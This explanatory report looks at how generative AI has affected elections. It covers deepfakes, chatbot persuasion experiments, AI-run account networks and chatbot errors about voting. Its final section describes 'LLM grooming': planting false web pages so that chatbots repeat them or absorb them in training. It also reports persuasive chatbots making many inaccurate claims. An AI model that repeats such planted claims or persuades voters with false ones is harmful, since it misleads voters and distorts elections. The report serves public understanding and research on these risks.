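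Simon, Altay and Mercier attributed the limited threat mainly to the difficulty of reaching and persuading people. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers another explanation. It found that influencers and political consultants made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, to avoid legal trouble and reputational damage. If this is right, deceptive deepfakes could become more common where those risks decrease, even if persuading people remains just as hard.

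The News Literacy Project, an American education charity, collected about 1,000 falsehoods about the US election, and 6% involved generative AI, according to VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election*. Kapoor and Narayanan report that the charity found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content. Meta's *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections* (2024) put AI content about elections, politics and social topics at under 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated during major elections. Meta had an interest in a low number, and its figure covers only what fact-checkers chose to rate, which may differ from what users saw.

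AI content can also reach more people than its share of posts suggests. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) sorted misinformation posts with images or videos into three groups and called a post viral if its reposts, likes and replies put it in the top 1% for the month. It then divided each group's share of the viral posts by its share of all the posts. A ratio above 1 means that the group's posts went viral more often than average.

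| Type of post | Images | Videos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-generated | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| Edited | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| Real but miscaptioned | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The AI ratios rose sharply in mid-2024 and mid-2025. But at a ratio of 1.56, AI content that makes up 1% of posts would make up only about 1.6% of viral posts, which is consistent with the finding that AI content was a small part of the total.

### Viral messages in India

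Public posts reveal little about countries where people get much of their political news through private messages. India is one such country, and its business leaders had ranked misinformation first among the risks it faced. In *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, Kiran Garimella studied over a million WhatsApp items from more than 1,000 groups, which about 400 people in three villages had agreed to share. Garimella took the roughly 2,000 items that WhatsApp had marked as "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023 and had each one examined by hand.

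Fewer than a dozen, or under 0.6%, were recognisably AI-generated. They included pictures of a futuristic railway station supposedly in the city of Ayodhya, and a video of a muscular Hindu monk making hateful remarks about Muslims. Garimella argues that the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party had little need for AI, because it already had a large network for spreading messages on WhatsApp.

The study gives a rare view of private messaging, but its last messages were sent about six months before voting began in April 2024, and its volunteers were not a representative sample. Garimella found no AI-written text, but acknowledges that this may be because such text is hard to recognise.

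Evidence from the campaign itself supports this. India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit checks suspicious material that people send to a WhatsApp tipline. In an article published by the World Economic Forum (2024), it reported seeing fewer deepfakes than videos with synthetic audio added, along with many cheap fakes. The news site Context also reported that most of the manipulated content sent to the tipline was made with simple methods. But people only report what they find suspicious, so a tipline is likely to miss the most convincing fakes.

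### New Hampshire, Slovakia and Romania

People who think the skeptics are too relaxed often cite three cases. The first is a robocall that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice. Two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary in January 2024, it told voters to stay home and save their vote for November. State investigators estimated that it went to between 5,000 and 25,000 phones. A street magician said he made the audio in 20 minutes for $1, according to *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The political consultant who hired him received a $6 million federal fine. The consultant also faced criminal charges, but a jury acquitted him in 2025.

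AI made the call cheap and quick, but Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a voice impersonator could have recorded the same message. They also doubt that many people believed the president was phoning to ask them not to vote. Biden won easily even though supporters had to write in his name, so the call did not change the winner, but nobody knows how many people it kept at home.

The Slovak case is harder to dismiss because the fake appeared two days before the national election of 30 September 2023. In an audio clip that spread online, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk to a journalist about buying votes. Both said the clip was fake, and fact-checkers found signs that it was made with AI. It was harder to rebut because it came out during the legal pause in campaigning. Smer, Robert Fico's party, then won with 23% to Progressive Slovakia's 18%.

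Any votes that the clip changed would have shown up in the exit polls, which ask people how they have just voted. The narrow lead that two of them gave Progressive Slovakia is therefore not evidence that the clip swung the election, though it encouraged that idea. Smer had also led most opinion polls for months. To account for the whole gap between the parties, the clip would have needed to move about one voter in 40 from Progressive Slovakia to Smer. This seems unlikely for a clip released two days before the vote, but it could have moved fewer people, and no study has measured its effect.

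Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single digits, came first in the first round of Romania's presidential election in November 2024, with 23% of the vote. Romanian intelligence documents then described a coordinated TikTok campaign involving paid influencers and thousands of accounts that suddenly became active. The Constitutional Court annulled the election in December. In its ruling, the court mentioned the undisclosed use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence, but it did not identify a deepfake that had misled voters.

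The main accusations in Romania concerned hidden payments and coordinated accounts, neither of which requires generative AI. Researchers have not established how much of Georgescu's vote came from the TikTok campaign. At least some voters did want a candidate like him, since George Simion, a nationalist ally of Georgescu, won 41% in the first round of the repeat election in May 2025. The Romanian case gives more reason to worry about social media than to doubt the skeptics' view of AI fakes.

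### No evidence of an effect and evidence of no effect

All these studies count known cases, and none estimates how many votes a fake changed. That would require comparing voters who saw a fake with similar voters who did not, and only the platforms have data on who saw what. The studies therefore can't rule out that fakes changed votes. Stockwell (2025), in *Lessons Learned*, found the lack of evidence of an effect reassuring but called for urgent access to platform data.

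The lack of observed effects still carries some weight, because researchers would have noticed some kinds of effect. For example, a fake that sent large numbers of voters to the wrong polling place would have produced complaints and odd turnout figures, though a small shift of opinion would not.

A rough calculation shows how few votes a fake might shift. TechInformed mentions fake audio clips of the Labour leader Keir Starmer from October 2023, some of which had 1.5 million views. If every view came from a different British voter and one in 100 of them abandoned Labour as a result, both generous assumptions, the party would have lost 15,000 of the 28.8 million votes cast in 2024, or 0.05%. Spread evenly, that is 23 votes in each of the 650 constituencies, enough to matter in Hendon, which Labour won by 15 votes, and in very few other seats. A comparison with the polls could not detect a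 change this small.

Sixteen clips with the same reach and effect would have moved 0.8%, far less than Labour's ten-point lead but enough to decide more of the close seats. The low counts are therefore good evidence against a large national effect only if they are roughly complete.

Counts of AI fakes almost certainly miss some kinds of content. Investigators could recognise many CopyCop articles because the operators had forgotten to delete their instructions to the AI, and a more careful operation would have left no such clue. Investigators also mostly cannot see private messages. Stockwell warns that fewer fact-checkers watch local contests and that voters may be more open-minded about the candidates, so a fake could have more effect there and be less likely to be counted.

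Precautions may also help explain the low counts in 2024. Tuquero reports that Meta's and OpenAI's tools rejected hundreds of thousands of requests for images of US candidates. Daniel Schiff, a policy researcher at Purdue University, thinks that such safeguards, new state laws and public attention all helped. If he is right, the counts are low partly because people responded to the alarm, so they don't show that it was baseless. But the safeguards were far from complete, and PolitiFact easily got Meta's tool to produce images that could have supported the false story about Haitian immigrants eating pets.

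### The harms that CETaS did find

CETaS did not conclude that AI had been harmless. In the UK, people made pornographic deepfakes of women politicians, several of whom told Channel 4 News that they felt distressed or sick. Stockwell thinks that more such cases could discourage women from standing for office. A deepfake can cause this harm even if nobody believes it, so arguments that voters are hard to persuade do not apply.

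CETaS also found social media users who couldn't tell whether election material was real. In one case, Mark Matlock, a Reform UK candidate, had a profile picture that looked AI-edited. A false rumour spread that he did not exist, and he received online abuse. Stockwell blames exaggerated talk about AI threats for creating the conditions in which such rumours thrive, much as Simon and Altay had warned.

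In the United States, some people claimed that Biden's televised address on leaving the race was a fake, and Trump said the same of a genuine photograph of a crowd at a Harris rally. When CNN reported that Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, had posted offensive comments on a pornography site, he blamed AI. This probably did not help him much, as he lost by almost 15 points.

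The evidence for a wider loss of trust has the same weakness as the evidence on votes. Users' comments show that some people were confused, but not how many, or whether AI made the confusion worse. CETaS may be right that the erosion of trust is a more serious danger than changed election results, but it measured neither.

### Elections in 2025

More than 100 national elections were due in 2025. That November, Stockwell (2025) reported in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* that criminals were using deepfakes of politicians to promote financial scams, other people were using AI to try to keep voters at home, and more sophisticated fakes were making debunking harder. He added that some political parties were making the problem worse.

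The best documented scams come from the Canadian election of April 2025, when fraudsters bought Facebook ads with deepfakes of Mark Carney, the prime minister. By the end of one day shortly before the vote, Meta had removed only 55% of the fraudulent pages that researchers had identified, and slightly altered versions often reappeared, according to *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites* by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. The same centre concluded in *The Canadian Information Ecosystem during the 2025 Federal Election* that manipulation of all kinds had not changed the outcome but was eroding trust.

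BlackScore's *Election Deepfakes Evolved* (2026) lists other cases. BlackScore sells detection software and so has a reason to stress the threat, but two of its examples match Stockwell's concern about turnout. Hours before polls opened in the Buenos Aires city election in May, two deepfake videos falsely announced that a candidate had withdrawn. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October, a fake news bulletin imitating the broadcaster RTÉ made the same claim about Catherine Connolly. Connolly won with 63% of the vote, so the fake did not decide that election. The Argentine candidate came a distant third, but she might have done so without the videos.

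### AI in ordinary campaigning

In a Demos poll of over 2,000 UK voters before the May 2026 local elections, 30% said they had seen AI content about politicians (Lepper, 2026, *Almost one in three voters saw ‘deepfake’ AI content of candidates*). Nobody checked what they had seen. Some had probably mistaken real images for AI, and other voters had probably seen AI content without noticing.

Politicians and their staff now make some of this content themselves. Wack and colleagues report that Andrew Cuomo's team released realistic deepfakes during the 2025 New York mayoral race. Some attacked his opponent Zohran Mamdani, and others showed Cuomo doing various jobs around the city. The White House shared AI content showing Trump as a Jedi and as Superman, which nobody was likely to think was real. Campaigns can also pay to reach an audience, while ordinary users have to attract one, so the reassuring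 record of 2024 may be a poor guide to the effects of deepfakes made by campaigns.

In the Netherlands, the Party for Freedom opened its general election campaign with an AI-generated video of the country under Sharia law, according to BlackScore. Candidates from the party also shared deepfakes of police leading rival politicians away in handcuffs, and most of this material carried no AI label. The fear of legal trouble and embarrassment that may have restrained creators in 2024 did not stop these candidates.

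Neither Wack and colleagues nor BlackScore estimates how many votes such material changes. Earlier field experiments suggest that political ads in general have small effects, but they did not test deepfakes of an opponent. A direct test would show AI ads to randomly chosen voters and compare their votes with those of people who saw ordinary ads from the same campaign.

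## Persuasive chatbots and networks of AI-run accounts

Counts of viral deepfakes leave out private conversations with chatbots, replies from automated accounts that pass for people, and wrong answers to questions about how to vote. Simon, Altay and Mercier excluded chatbots' errors from their 2023 analysis, and skeptics' doubts about tailored messages are based on trials that mostly tested one-way messages. Researchers have since tested chatbots that can argue back in experiments with more than 100,000 people.

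### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, published in *Science* in December 2025 as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In it, 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

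A 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 3.6 points more than the message did. Trials of one-way messages therefore underestimate how persuasive a chatbot can be with people willing to talk to it.

The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, produced a shift of 10.6 points, against 8.3 when the researchers told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Training also made models more persuasive. In one method, a second model scored at least a dozen possible replies at each turn and picked the one it predicted would persuade best. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial one, so a propagandist would not need a big AI company's cooperation.

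Personalisation added little to the chatbots' persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues report in the Science manuscript that they gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age and party. On average this added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no personalisation method added more than one point. The skeptics were right about this kind of targeting. Mercier had expected any real gain to come from answering each reader's objections, which every chatbot in the experiment could do. But the number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation between conditions, so the chatbots may have persuaded people mainly by making more claims.

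When the chatbots made more claims, they also made more false ones. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, judged 81% of all the claims accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when the researchers told it to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

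The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that David Rand, a senior author, suspects a chatbot under pressure to produce more facts eventually runs out of true ones. Rand adds that accurate claims can still mislead by omission.

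### Arguing for a candidate

A companion study in Nature by Lin and colleagues, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's opinions of candidates. About two months before the 2024 US election, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

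The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118 participants), voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by about 10 points. Rand called this "a shockingly large effect". The American effect may have been smaller because most voters had made up their minds about Trump years before.

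The 3.9-point shift is movement on a scale of support for Harris, not the share of voters who changed sides. A Trump voter who moves from 10 to 14 on that scale is still a Trump voter.

Facts mattered here as well, since the chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using any. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same journal, that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to stick to the facts.

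Waldron says the 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect of traditional ads. The ad data come from earlier experiments with different participants and settings. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) criticise this comparison in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and make a direct one instead.

### Chatbots against ads, debaters and canvassers

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues showed some Americans a short video arguing that illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Others discussed the issue with one of four chatbots. The video raised support for the policy by 13.5 percentage points compared with an unrelated video, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 points.

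In an earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, older models had been only about as persuasive as campaign ads. Better models could explain the difference, but the newer chatbots also wrote more than twice as many words per conversation, and the researchers had changed the instructions. The fact-heavy instruction, which had worked so well in Britain, helped some models slightly and made GPT-4.1 considerably less persuasive.

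Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The AI stayed ahead even after the debaters had practised against it. It lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to replies of about 50 words, sent at human speed.

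There is some evidence on behaviour too. In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and AI raised it by 21p. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI led more UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. None of these experiments recorded how anyone voted.

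The effects fade, though not at once.

| Study | Time since conversation | Share of effect left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | 1 month | About a third |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | 5 weeks | About 40% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 5–10 months | 14% |

In the last of these, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. Such conversations would therefore help a campaign most in the final weeks before a vote.

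### Getting voters to talk to a chatbot

The skeptics can reply that researchers paid these people to listen. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news however widely AI spreads, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have focused on how much a message persuades each person and neglected how many people it reaches.

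The human persuaders' results support this. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, even randomly chosen members of the public shifted opinion by 4.7 points, and professional canvassers by 6.9. The field experiments in general elections found an average effect of zero. Opinions on a policy are easier to change than a vote, but some of the gap probably arises because the 2026 experiments paid people for their attention.

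Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of getting that attention. They bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot, then ran a second campaign that offered each person $1. They also priced conversations on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. A conversation cost between $2.39 and $3.68, while showing someone a video ad on YouTube cost about five cents at election-season prices. Assuming that each conversation raised support by 5 percentage points a month later, they estimated that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video ads.

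The chatbots look cheaper only because of how the researchers discounted the ads. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an ad's effect in an experiment would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, and did not discount the chatbots at all. With the median answer, an ad would raise support by 5 × 0.14 = 0.7 points, and a persuaded voter would cost $0.05 ÷ 0.007, or about $7. Persuading a voter with a chatbot would then cost roughly seven to ten times as much. Newer models are more persuasive, but not by enough to close that gap.

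It is also hard to get many people to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering $1, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The table shows what that rate would mean in an imaginary election.

| Step | Number | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voters | 10 million | Assumption |
| Voters who see the ad | 5 million | Assumption |
| Voters who talk to the chatbot | 44,000 | 73 in 8,253, as in the Meta trial |
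| Voters it wins over | 2,200 | 5 in 100, as in the survey experiment a month later |

The last row assumes that people who click on an ad are as persuadable as paid participants, and that a vote is as easy to change as an opinion on college fees. Both assumptions probably favour the chatbot, but it still wins only 0.02% of the electorate. If all 10 million voters saw the ad and the effect were 20 points, about what newer models achieved immediately after a conversation, the chatbot would win about 18,000 voters, or 0.18%, which could decide a very close race. The campaign in the table would cost only about $160,000, so its main limit is the number of people willing to talk to the chatbot.

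### The forecast of AI swarms

An automated account can avoid this difficulty by replying to people where they already talk. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), Schroeder, Cha and 20 colleagues, including Rand and van der Linden, warn that AI could run influence operations (organised and usually covert efforts to shift opinion) with little human help. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to responses as they arrive, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

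The main danger they describe is false consensus. People take cues from what others seem to think, but agreement among strangers is informative only if they reached their views independently. A thousand accounts run by one operator could look like a thousand people with independent opinions. Varying the accounts' wording and posting times would also help them escape detection, because platforms often look for accounts that behave too much alike.

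Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1% of users saw 70% of its content. They argue that AI could remove the limits on cost and speed that held back human operators. But they present the harms as conditional, and their evidence that AI agents can coordinate does not show that readers would pay attention.

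Researchers have so far found a lot of automation but little evidence that it influences people. Clemson University researchers identified a network of at least 686 AI-run accounts that posted more than 130,000 times during the 2024 US campaign, but these counts don't measure how many people read the posts or changed their minds because of them.

Graphika, a company that investigates influence operations, reviewed a range of cases in *Cheap Tricks* (2025), by Sadek and Fulde-Hardy. AI had made these operations faster and larger, but the content was poor and attracted little genuine engagement. CopyCop, the Russian-linked operation that left its chatbot instructions in its articles, set up more than 200 websites in 2025. A network probably based in China passed off articles from Chinese state television as its own, but left the broadcaster's logo on some pictures. Leaked documents suggest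 that a Chinese company, GoLaxy, wanted to build something much closer to a swarm, but Graphika had seen no compelling evidence of such a campaign.

Engagement can be hard to judge. Shadow Play, a pro-China network that used AI voiceovers, got 120 million views on YouTube, yet Sadek and Fulde-Hardy conclude that it failed to gain organic engagement. They also report that a French government agency credited CopyCop with very high visibility, although its posts drew few responses. A swarm like the one Schroeder and colleagues describe would be much harder to find than these networks, so the fact that none has been recorded is weaker evidence than the low engagement of the networks that researchers did find.

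In October 2026, OpenAI described two newer campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, and banned the accounts behind them. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by local people who apparently did not know whom they worked for. They used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

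In both campaigns, the parts that spread furthest got their credibility from something other than AI, such as a research centre or a news outlet. This fits the skeptics' view that people judge a message by its source. It also shows how AI could help such campaigns, by supplying documents and articles for a false source to publish under its name. An official denial shows that a claim got noticed, though not that people believed it, and OpenAI can see only what operators do with its own products.

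### Chatbots as sources for voters

Companies that run popular chatbots already have users, so they would not face the obstacle that makes campaign chatbots so weak, which is finding people willing to talk. Before the November 2026 US midterms, 21% of adults told AP-NORC pollsters that they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). In the imaginary election above, 21% would be 2.1 million voters. If every chatbot favoured the same candidate and won over 5 in 100 of these voters, that candidate would gain 105,000 votes, nearly 50 times as many as from the ad campaign. This is an extreme case, because rival companies would all have to favour the same candidate, and a quick question is unlikely to have the effect of a sustained argument. Simon and Altay also expect users to notice most such manipulation.

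Ordinary mistakes are better documented than deliberate bias. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. It found that 14% of the answers on voting logistics in October 2026 were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the ordinary website.

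Nobody has to share these errors, because each person who asks can get the wrong answer directly. Regular use of chatbots for election information therefore gives errors the wide reach that the 2023 paper doubted. Multiplying 14% by 21% does not give the share of Americans who were misled, however, because the poll asked about candidates and ballot issues, the test asked about how to vote, and many people who got a wrong answer would have seen the right one elsewhere.

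People can also cause errors deliberately by planting false web pages for chatbots to find. Many chatbots search the web before they answer. If a voter asks about an obscure local candidate and most of the search results repeat the same invented scandal, the chatbot may treat them as independent reports and summarise the scandal as fact. Planted pages can also end up in the text used to train new models. A false claim that appears often enough there may influence answers even when the chatbot does not search. Schroeder and colleagues call this second method "LLM grooming".

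The Pravda network, a pro-Kremlin operation, is suspected of trying to get its claims into chatbots' answers. It copies its articles across hundreds of web domains that are awkward to use and get few human visitors, so the articles are probably meant for the programs that collect text for AI companies. Low engagement, usually a sign that an influence operation has failed, would not mean failure here. However, the design of the sites does not show how often chatbots repeat their claims. The risk is probably greatest on subjects that reliable sources barely cover, where a few hundred planted pages could outnumber everything else.
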